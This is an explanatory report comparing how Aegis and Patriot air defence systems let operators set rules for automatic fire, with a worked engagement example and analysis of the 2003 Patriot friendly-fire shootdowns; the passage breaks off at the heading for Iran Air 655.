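# Mission-configured and fixed-mode control of autonomous weapons: effects on operator attention, responsibility and legal compliance

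## What does an operator control in an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to fire to impact. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn cite two that the United States fielded in the 1980s: the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends a ship at short range. Both can detect an incoming threat and fire at it faster than any person could.

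People still decide where to place an autonomous weapon, when to switch it on and what it may shoot at. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that every existing autonomous weapon operates under some form of human control. Weapons differ in how many limits operators can set and how many are built in. The US Navy's Aegis air defence system lets operators write rules for automatic fire for each mission, while Patriot offers a few modes whose logic its designers fixed in advance.

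### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The United States defines its terms in *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). The wording may change, because a presidential memo orders an update of the directive, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may do other tasks by itself, including tracking and identifying objects, timing the shot and steering to the target. A common example, also given in the directive, is the "fire and forget" missile. A pilot selects an aircraft and launches the missile, which homes in with its own seeker. Missiles of this kind that find their target only after launch still count as semi-autonomous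 if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on how people use the missile as well as how it is built.

An autonomous weapon needs no such selection. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area looking for something to hit, and it falls under this definition if its operator lets it strike whatever matches a stored description. (Most loitering munitions, according to Boulanin and colleagues, are meant to fly with a human watching.)

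The directive's third term is the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Close-In Weapon System fits this definition when it fires on its own while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, even though a person can interrupt it.

Under these definitions, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a "specific target group", but a type of aircraft or a model of tank does not. This distinction is important for comparing Aegis and Patriot. An operator who enters a rule that the ship should fire at anything approaching above a certain speed has described a class of objects, but has not selected a target in the directive's sense. However carefully the operator wrote the rule, the weapon that applies it is autonomous, because the official categories depend on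 who selects the target and not on who wrote the selection rules.

Boulanin and colleagues describe autonomous weapons from the user's side as triggered by their environment, so the person who activates one does not know exactly what it will hit, where, or when. They count landmines as arguably one of the oldest and crudest examples, although the Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. On this description, the operator no longer chooses the individual target. The operator can still limit which targets the weapon may select, and can watch it and intervene.

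### What an interface lets a person do

An operator sets those limits and keeps watch through an interface. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes it as the physical link between operators and machine. It combines hardware and software, including buttons, touchscreens, dashboards and the programs behind them. She also cites the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an interface as all the parts of an interactive system that give a user information and controls for a specific task.

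On a warship defending itself near a busy air route, for example, sensors produce a track for each object they detect, which records its position, speed, course and assigned identity. Before the watch begins, an operator might configure the system never to fire automatically at tracks inside the civil air corridor. During the watch, the operator monitors the display. If the system prepares to fire at a track that looks wrong, the operator overrides it by cancelling that engagement or taking control manually. If the situation becomes too confused to trust the automation at all, the operator can deactivate automatic fire.

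An operator can configure the weapon hours before anything appears on the screen, whereas the other actions respond to events. Configuration also gets less attention. Diplomats have discussed these weapons for years in the Group of Governmental Experts, a UN forum in Geneva. Puscas explains their interest in interfaces by two functions, monitoring the system and overriding or deactivating it when it goes wrong. She includes configuration in her own list of what interfaces do, but not as one of the functions that explain the diplomats' interest.

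She cautions that an interface works as a means of control only if people can achieve their aims with it and are trained to use it. A crew that does not understand what the settings do cannot control the weapon by adjusting its limits.

### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues divide the ways to limit an autonomous weapon into control over its parameters of use, control over its environment, and control through human–machine interaction.

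Parameters of use include the types of target, the area and duration of operation, the size of the weapon's effects, and fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon shut down or abort. They can also include a list of places the weapon must not strike, such as hospitals. A target profile, the stored description an object has to match, can use heat, weight, speed or electromagnetic signature. These limits are most dependable when the target is military by nature. An incoming missile remains a missile throughout its flight, but a bridge or a house can stop being a lawful target within an hour without any change that a sensor would detect.

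Control over the environment means arranging the surroundings so that the weapon is unlikely to hit the wrong target. Air defence forces use radar and radio to warn civil aircraft and ships to stay out of the area while a weapon is active. Armies have put fences and warning signs around minefields. These did not protect civilians well enough, and the Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, which suggests that militaries should not rely on this kind of control alone.

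The remaining kind of control is supervising the weapon and intervening while it is in use, and existing weapons vary widely in how they handle this. Robotic sentry guns detect a target and pass the decision to fire to a human command centre. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, fire without human approval, but the crew can switch them off where their use would be a problem.

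These controls can partly substitute for one another. A weapon in an area with no civilians needs less supervision than one in crowded airspace. But Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone will be enough in most combat, because circumstances change after the limits are set. They conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

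The two reasons to impose such limits are to keep one's own forces safe and to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three duties under this law recur in arguments about autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits them from launching an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require those who plan and carry out attacks to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These duties bind people, and Boulanin and colleagues stress that humans, not the weapon, apply the law and answer for violations.

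### Mission-configured and fixed-mode designs

Boulanin and colleagues note that builders can program limits on area and time into a weapon, or users can set them directly. Applying this distinction to all the rules of automatic fire gives two kinds of interface, one in which builders fix the rules and one in which users set them.

A mission-configured design is an interface that lets operators set the rules and limits of automatic action for each mission, namely the targets, area, time and conditions for firing. A fixed-mode design is an interface that lets operators select from a few operating modes but hardly change their decision logic, which the designer set. Two modes are common. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes an engagement and fires only if a human authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it.

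In their pure forms, the designs allocate the limits as follows.

| Limit | Mission-configured design | Fixed-mode design |
|---|---|---|
| What the sensors and software can do at all | Designer, at design | Designer, at design |
| Types of target | Commander and operator, before the mission | Designer, at design |
| Conditions for automatic firing | Commander and operator, before the mission; operator may adjust during it | Designer, at design |
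| Area and time of automatic action | Commander and operator, before the mission; operator may adjust during it | Designer, at design; commander, before the mission, by placing the weapon and deciding when to switch it on |
| Semi-automatic or automatic mode | Commander, before the mission; operator, during it | Commander, before the mission; operator, during it |
| Stopping an engagement | Operator, during the mission | Operator, during the mission |

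The two designs differ in the middle rows but not in the top row or the bottom two. The top row is the same for both because an operator can write rules only about what the sensors measure and the software records.

No real weapon matches either column exactly. Aegis is closer to the mission-configured end of the scale, and Patriot is closer to the fixed end. A vehicle's active protection system would be even closer to the fixed end than Patriot if the crew can do little more than turn it on and off. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous, by which they mean how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. That is a different scale, because two weapons could have the same discretion on a given day even if a crew set one weapon's limits that morning and an engineering team set the other's years before.

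Differences in performance between mission-configured and fixed-mode weapons should not all be attributed to the interface. The life cycle that the Group of Governmental Experts set out in 2018 places mission planning, in which somebody defines target profiles and rules of engagement, in the same phase as user training and standard operating procedures. A service that expects its crews to write rules will presumably train them to do so. If those crews then perform better, the training may be the reason.

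An operator's control also depends on the force's rules, training and staffing. A navy could buy a fully configurable system but forbid anyone aboard to alter the settings that headquarters sent, which would leave its operators in much the same position as the crew of a fixed-mode weapon. An army could teach crews the logic of a fixed-mode weapon so thoroughly that they know where it tends to go wrong, even though they cannot change it. For staffing, Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads on them plus one safety officer. One vehicle with one payload would need three people, whichever type of interface they used.

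### Why "in the loop" misses the difference

Public debate usually classifies autonomous weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a human on the loop watches and can stop an engagement. When the human is out of the loop, the weapon fires and nobody can intervene.

Officials still describe human control as being "in the loop". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (Bloomberg, carried by NDTV, 2026) describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April but did not publish. In it, the Pentagon contrasts current "human in the loop" practice, where a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When asked for comment, an official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It is unclear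 what this commits anyone to. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between deciding to begin an operation, choosing targets within it, and using a particular weapon against a particular target. A human could be "in the loop" at either of the first two stages while the weapon ran in automatic mode.

Even when everyone means the weapon's own loop, "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe the operator's role in the last moments before firing, not who set the rules for firing. Suppose two air defence crews have their systems in automatic mode and are watching their screens, able to stop an engagement. The first crew spent the previous evening deciding which tracks the system could fire at, in which sector and under what conditions, while the second selected "automatic" from a menu. Both crews are on the loop. If either switches to semi-automatic mode, it moves into the loop, but the rules were still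 set by the same people. In the table above, the loop terms cover the bottom two rows, where the designs are the same.

Some participants in the Geneva talks have moved toward broader terms. Puscas considers "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced by the advocacy group Article 36, more precise than references to "the loop". She also quotes a 2020 report of the Group of Governmental Experts, according to which effective control may come from the limits people place on the weapon and its environment, and not necessarily from direct manual control. By that definition, the work an operator does before the mission could count as control.

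The loop terms still matter because a person who can stop an engagement can respond to a fact that no rule-writer foresaw. Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. A rule set the night before can be out of date by morning, though less badly than one set at the factory. But militaries mostly reserve automatic fire for attacks that leave too little time for a human to carry out every step from identification to firing. A supervisor with a few seconds to act may or may not stop one bad engagement, and limits that somebody set earlier determine what the weapon does in the meantime.

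## How does each design decide whether to fire?

Aegis and Patriot follow much the same steps. A radar detects an object, the computer opens a track on it, the crew or the software assigns the track an identity, and then the crew or the software decides whether to launch a missile. The systems differ in how a crew hands identification and firing over to the software, and in how much of the software's logic the crew can set.

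### Aegis from detection to launch

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a single system that covers every step "from detection to kill". Its main radar can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles at the same time. The crew works in the Combat Information Center, a room of consoles inside the ship.

*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models the eleven people who stand air defence watch in the combat information centre of a cruiser that coordinates the defence of an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The model comes from *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (2003), a master's thesis Calfee wrote while serving as a Navy lieutenant. Calfee interviewed experienced air defence specialists and simplified the equipment's performance to avoid using classified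 information, so the thesis is a better guide to how the rules work than to the settings ships use.

In this account, sailors at the radar, electronic warfare and data-link consoles detect a contact and report it. The officers in charge of air defence then classify it as friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile, based on its altitude, speed, course, point of origin, radar emissions, any answer to a radio call, and its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The ship transmits an IFF interrogation pulse, and a transponder on the aircraft returns a code. Civil and military aircraft both use a mode that identifies them to air traffic control and another that reports their altitude, but only military aircraft use the encrypted mode. Transponders can fail, so a missing reply does not mean that an aircraft is hostile. If the officers are still unsure, they can order a radio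 query or a warning, or send a fighter to look. If they decide to shoot, they order the missile systems supervisor to fire.

The watch team can do all of this by hand, or it can save time by giving parts of the work to the software through doctrine statements. In Aegis, a doctrine statement is a stored rule that makes the system identify or engage tracks that meet set conditions, whereas "doctrine" in most military writing means official guidance for people. Calfee describes five kinds of Aegis doctrine, three for managing tracks and two for controlling weapons.

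IFF doctrine automatically interrogates contacts at the ranges and bearings the team has chosen. Identification doctrine assigns an identity to tracks that match chosen values for altitude, speed, course and similar properties. Crews typically use it to pick out airliners, which fly predictably. Drop-Track doctrine removes false tracks, such as weather clutter, before they reach the screen. Crews can switch these three on separately or together, so a team could let the software interrogate every contact while sailors identified each one themselves.

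All three affect what people see when they decide whether to launch a missile, though none launches one itself. An identification statement with loose limits could label a military aircraft as an airliner, and a loose Drop-Track statement could hide a real aircraft as clutter. If a weapons statement uses the assigned identity as one of its conditions, an identification error also affects the decision to fire.

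The two weapons doctrines, Auto-Standard Missile (Auto SM) and Auto-Special, differ in whether the crew or the system fires, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Under Auto SM, the system identifies threatening targets and notifies the crew, who engage them manually. Under Auto-Special, the system fires at threats that meet the set parameters unless a person halts the engagement.

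Calfee makes a less sharp distinction. He writes that weapons doctrine, depending on how the team specifies it, either readies the missiles so that a sailor has only to press the fire button or completes the engagement without anyone pressing it. In both accounts, the crew chooses in advance whether a person or the software fires at a described class of tracks. Calfee and Rowe present Auto-Special specifically as a defence against a fast anti-ship missile that the ship detects only at very close range.

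### Who writes the rules aboard ship

According to Calfee, the watch team determines the parameters beforehand and enters them into the system. His model lists skills for each team member. Only the combat systems coordinator, who monitors and repairs the equipment, has "AEGIS Doctrine Employment", while the tactical action officers and anti-air warfare coordinators have "Battle Doctrine" instead. This suggests that officers decide what the rules should achieve and the coordinator manages them in the system, although Calfee does not say so explicitly.

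Navy documents confirm that people aboard are meant to do this work. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship combat system manuals, requires them to cover the "manual insertion" of doctrine, which adjusts and selects the system's automated reactions to threats and surroundings. It also calls for a volume to help combat system personnel develop their ship's doctrine, emphasizing what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. The specification shows what the Navy expects, but crews may use this freedom more or less than it implies.

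The captain exercises authority through battle orders, the standing instructions for how a ship will fight. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training presentation apparently written for commanding officers, advises them to state how much freedom the tactical action officer has to release weapons. It also recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses, so that a crew can ready its weapons quickly if a calm situation turns into combat. A captain who limits an officer's freedom to release weapons would presumably also want to approve any statement that lets the system fire without that officer's consent. But Calfee does not say whose approval a statement needs, or whether the officer on watch may alter one while on duty. The console allows changes during a deployment, and each ship's orders would have to specify who may make them.

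### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and an engagement control station. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. According to *FM 44-100-2*, an Army field manual, a tactical director and an assistant sit at two consoles in the headquarters, and a panel between them shows the status of every battery. The battalion answers to an Air Force authority that controls permission to engage.

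In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and other Army air defence systems, describes a Patriot engagement. The radar detects an object and the system classifies it. People add outside information and context, and apply the rules of engagement. An operator must then approve the launch in semi-automatic mode, but not in automatic mode. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

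A separate switch controls identification. Kahn and colleagues report that in manual identification mode, the operator judges each track from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. In automatic identification mode, the software assigns an identity from the same information. Each of the two switches has two positions, so a crew has at most four combinations.

Hawley regards Patriot's semi-automatic mode as a small step beyond the Army's earlier Hawk missile system, and its automatic mode as a much larger one. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the company had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer mostly ran the battle.

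Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard, whose task was to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace, where it is much more likely to misidentify a track. Commanders in most wars also tolerate far less risk than they would in a nuclear one. Hawley calls the logic "brittle", meaning that it cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. The evidence that the logic came from Safeguard is a conversation he remembers, but that origin fits his account of why the Army kept the mode. The logic was already available, and planners could imagine Cold War situations in which a mostly automated defence would be useful.

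His main criticism is that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Operators can choose the mode and stop a shot, but they can do little to influence what the system does in between.

Hawley describes batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq as being in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could leave ballistic missiles to the software and deal with aircraft themselves. Commanders in that war also improvised an intermediate setting by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This gave them a second look at each target, but an order to prepare a launcher would also release any shot that was waiting, which contributed to the loss of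 a US Navy jet.

### Orders that govern a Patriot crew

Patriot crews also work under orders that vary by theatre of war. Kahn and colleagues list rules of engagement, weapons control status orders, criteria for firing in self-defence, and airspace control orders. Both the Army and the Navy use such controls, partly to prevent crews from shooting down friendly aircraft.

Weapons control status sets how certain a crew must be before it fires. American usage has three levels. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

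U.S. Air Force doctrine treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. In 2003, however, after Patriot units had shot down two allied aircraft, the Air Force withdrew their authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could then fire only when the Air Force specifically authorised the shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that procedure to work, and he reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The restrictions left crews with almost no practical freedom to use automatic mode, although the mode switch itself had not changed.

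### A worked example: one object, 100 seconds

The following example and all its settings are invented. A radar detects an object 30 km away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second. The object will arrive in 100 seconds. A cruise missile or a fast jet might fly at about this speed.

Suppose the defenders' interceptor missile averages 900 metres per second, and they want to hit the object at least 3 km away. The object reaches that distance after 90 seconds, and the interceptor takes a little over 3 seconds to get there. The defenders must therefore launch within about 87 seconds of detection.

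On a ship with an Aegis-style system, the watch team wrote a statement the evening before. The system is to fire automatically at any track that meets all of these conditions:

- its bearing from the ship is between 40 and 100 degrees
- its range is under 20 km
- its closing speed is above 250 metres per second
- it has given no valid friendly IFF reply.

In the first case, the object is an enemy missile on a bearing of 70 degrees. It comes within 20 km after 33 seconds, and the ship fires. The interceptor and the missile approach each other at a combined 1,200 metres per second, so they meet about 17 seconds later, 15 km from the ship. If the interceptor misses, the ship has time for another shot. Nobody on watch has to decide what to do about this missile, because the team decided the evening before how the ship would treat anything that met the four conditions.

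If the object is instead a friendly jet with a broken transponder, returning on the same bearing at the same speed, all four conditions are true again and the ship fires after 33 seconds unless someone stops it. In Calfee's simulation, a cautious officer takes up to 30 seconds to classify a contact and a balanced one up to 20, so a single slow classification could use up nearly all the time before launch. Calfee took these values from his interviews because he could find no experimental data. If the crew can abort the interceptor in flight, they have another 17 seconds.

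The team could have added an altitude ceiling of 300 metres to the statement. A missile skimming the sea would still trigger the rule, but a jet at 3,000 metres would not. But the ship would no longer fire automatically at a missile diving from high altitude, at least until it was low and very close. The team could also have reduced the range limit to 10 km, which would delay automatic launch until 67 seconds after detection and double the time for identifying the jet. The first interceptor would then meet a real missile 75 seconds after detection, leaving about 12 seconds to see whether it had hit and to launch again. Or the team could have told the system to ready an interceptor and wait for a sailor to press the button. The sailor would have had about 53 seconds to do so.

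In a Patriot battery, the designers' logic determines when the system is ready to engage. To keep the comparison fair, this section assumes that this also happens after 33 seconds. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes to engage the missile, and the operator has about 53 seconds to authorise the launch. If nobody does, the missile gets through. The system also proposes to engage the jet. The operator can call the battalion, which can ask Air Force controllers whether they have an aircraft with a failed transponder in the area. Under "weapons tight", the crew may fire only at tracks that have been positively identified as hostile. This rule does not fully protect the jet, because an aircraft flying straight at the battery may appear to be attacking, and the operator may then fire in self-defence.

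In automatic mode, Patriot fires at both the missile and the jet after 33 seconds. The operator has those 33 seconds to prevent the launch and another 17 to abort the interceptor. Weapons control status protects the jet only if the software applies it or a person intervenes in time. Before the mission, the commander could have chosen semi-automatic mode or kept the launchers on standby. In a purely fixed-mode design, nobody in the battery could have added an altitude ceiling.

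| | Aegis-style automatic rule | Patriot, semi-automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the conditions for engaging | Watch team, the evening before | Designers, years before | Designers, years before |
| Last human decision needed for a launch | Watch team activates the rule | Operator authorises this engagement, 33 to 87 seconds after detection | Commander or crew selects automatic mode |
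| Enemy missile | Ship fires at 33 seconds | Battery fires once the operator authorises it | Battery fires at 33 seconds |
| Friendly jet, failed IFF reply | Ship fires at 33 seconds unless stopped; does not fire if the team set the altitude ceiling | Battery fires only if the operator authorises it | Battery fires at 33 seconds unless stopped |

Under the team's first version of the rule, the ship is as dangerous to the jet as a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The freedom to write rules protects the pilot only if someone thought about failed transponders the evening before. Semi-automatic mode does not require that foresight, but it does require an operator who checks the proposal rather than simply accepting it.

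### How much of the difference lies in the interface?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two systems work very similarly. They describe automatic fire in almost the same words for both: the system engages threats that meet set parameters, and a person can halt the engagement. In their view, the important difference is how the two services organise people around the weapon.

The evidence for this is good. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics of Army training said it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even while Aegis is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and advises crews to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that does not reply. It also tells them to assume the contact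 is an enemy if time is short, so a well-trained Aegis crew might still have fired at the jet in the example.

Patriot's history also supports the organisational explanation. Hawley writes that when the Army fielded the system in January 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. By 2002 automatic mode was the default, although Patriot had offered the same choice between semi-automatic and automatic throughout. The Army had gained confidence in automatic mode by firing at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. An upgrade complicates the comparison, because from 1988 the Army had also adapted Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to take part in each step. Still, the history shows that an organisation can greatly change how a weapon is used without giving its crews a new kind of control.

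The CSET comparison is incomplete because the phrase "set parameters" does not specify who sets them. For Aegis, Kahn and colleagues rely partly on Calfee, who says the watch team does. For Patriot, they rely on a 1987 Army manual and do not say whose parameters the system applies. Hawley's account suggests that the designers set them. Two systems can therefore have matching functions but differ in who sets the conditions for firing, and this difference separates a mission-configured design from a fixed-mode one.

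The size of this gap depends on how Patriot crews use the criteria written for each theatre. If they load the criteria into the software, which then applies them to tracks, Patriot is closer to Aegis than Hawley's description suggests. If the criteria are only instructions for the people at the consoles, the gap is about as wide as he says. A manual from 1987 is too old to show which is true of the software that crews use now.

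The launchers on standby are the best evidence that the interface itself makes a difference, apart from training. Patriot commanders wanted to keep the automatic logic but check its targets before it fired, and they had to do this by holding back the launchers, which blocked shots at real missiles as well as at mistaken tracks. An Aegis crew with the same worry could have narrowed the rule for the doubtful class of tracks, or required a sailor's approval for that class alone. Better training would not have given a Patriot crew either option. After 2003 the Army taught trainees to query the system and check its classifications, which helps them use the existing modes well but does not add a setting between them.

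The remaining difference is how finely a crew can divide the work. An Aegis team can automate fire against one kind of track in one sector and keep all other fire under human control. A Patriot crew mostly makes one choice for everything its battery might engage, though ballistic missiles may be an exception. The larger Aegis watch team is a separate advantage, since a ship using Patriot's console would still have more people to question a track.

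An Aegis-style interface would also demand more of a Patriot crew. Someone in the battery would have to write the rules, work out how they would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and notice when they became outdated. Hawley reports that Patriot operators do not stay in hands-on roles long enough to become truly proficient with the two modes they already have.

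## What do the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns show?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. US Navy cruisers equipped with Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American F/A-18 in 2024. In all four cases, operators believed they were facing an attack.

| Aircraft | Weapon | What the crew thought it was | What led to the launch |
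|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, March 2003 | Patriot | A missile aimed at the battery's radar | Crew launched, probably in semi-automatic mode |
| US Navy F-18, April 2003 | Patriot | A ballistic missile | System fired automatically when a launcher became ready |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis | A military aircraft, descending | Crew judged it hostile; use of automatic doctrine unknown |
| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | Aegis | An anti-ship cruise missile | Captain decided to fire; use of automatic doctrine unknown |

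### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogation and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

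The Tornado's transponder was faulty, most likely because its power supply had failed, and the crew may have had no warning in the cockpit. A working encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement. But the inquiry also found fault with Patriot's software, which recognises hostile missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

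This finding is the best evidence in the four cases for a mission-configured design. It also helps show how far Patriot batteries adapted their software to each theatre. This battery's computer was applying generic criteria to this class of threat, which fits Hawley's picture of logic that the designers had fixed in advance. If somebody had narrowed the criteria for Iraq, the false symbol that the crew misjudged might never have appeared.

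But somebody would have had to supply the narrower criteria, and this battery was already missing other mission data. It had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that coalition aircraft used alongside the encrypted one. The inquiry thought poor communications might have contributed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. If it could not get its IFF codes, it might not have received criteria written for Iraq either. The Army could also have narrowed the criteria centrally before the invasion, which might have protected the Tornado without giving any crew a new control.

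Sources disagree on whether Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", but in the Ministry of Defence's summary "autonomous" seems to mean that the battery was isolated from its headquarters. The summary does not give the firing mode, but the crew had a minute to decide and then launched, so the system was probably in semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement of a wrongly identified track. They probably mean the Tornado, since the F-18 was lost to an automatic launch. Hawley, however, attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode.

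If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the crew made the final decision to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and given them little practice at spotting false alarms. Investigators believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Different training might therefore have saved the aircraft without any change to the interface.

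The American investigation gave a simpler explanation. US Central Command said that the transponder failure caused Patriot to misidentify the jet, and that the crew followed existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including return routes that planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. A different interface would have addressed only some of these factors.

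### The Navy F-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders began keeping Patriot launchers on standby. Hawley, who later worked on an Army Research Laboratory assessment of the two losses, gives this account of what followed:

1. Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Army later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement.
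3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. It found no ballistic missile, but it did find the F-18, and destroyed it.

Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The order to ready the launchers was a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would still have decided whether to fire once the launchers were ready.

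Kahn and colleagues describe the F-18 as an aircraft that Patriot misclassified. Hawley says that Patriot fired at a false track and the interceptor then found the F-18 nearby, which the system had never classified as a missile. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged. An Army board later decided there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch, but Hawley considers that a judgement made with hindsight.

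An Aegis-style interface would not have removed the false track. If the interference produced a track with the speed and course of a ballistic missile, that track would have met the conditions of any sensible rule for ballistic missiles. A rule that excluded friendly aircraft would not have helped either, because the software was applying its logic to the false track, not the jet.

A different interface could have prevented the unintended launch, however. An Aegis statement that readied the interceptor but left the firing to a sailor would have given the tactical director roughly what he wanted. Patriot's semi-automatic mode would also have separated preparing from firing, but operators would then have had very little time to authorise shots at real ballistic missiles. A clear warning that the system would fire as soon as a launcher was ready might have been enough.

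Crews that write rules can still make mode errors, and the rules could cause new ones. An Aegis watch officer might forget that a statement from the previous watch is still active, or misremember which tracks it covers. The tactical director had to keep track of one mode setting and the state of the launchers, but a crew with several active statements has more combinations to remember.

### The Defense Science Board's findings on Patriot

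A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Its full report is classified, but a summary is public. SpaceNews reported that the task force had concluded that Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The task force also criticised poor combat identification (telling friend from enemy) and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

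The identification problem was already known. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises and tests in the region. The briefing warned of "too many points of failure" and recommended operating Patriot manually rather than in automatic mode. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force, which called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

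Giving operators a greater role would not have been enough to prevent the Tornado shootdown. The crew probably already had to authorise the launch, and they did so because their screen showed the jet as a missile. They needed better information, perhaps from another unit's radar or from a controller who knew that coalition jets were returning to base. Neither mission-configured nor fixed-mode control provides that information, though both could use it.

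The findings also complicate the argument of Kahn and colleagues, who use Patriot as their example of how an organisation creates automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. Training and official guidance did encourage Patriot crews to trust the system. But Kahn and colleagues also report that the task force blamed Patriot's displays and software, as well as its protocols and operating philosophy, for being poorly suited to the mission. Part of the problem was therefore in the equipment, and better training would have helped crews notice that part but would not have fixed it.

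### Iran Air 655

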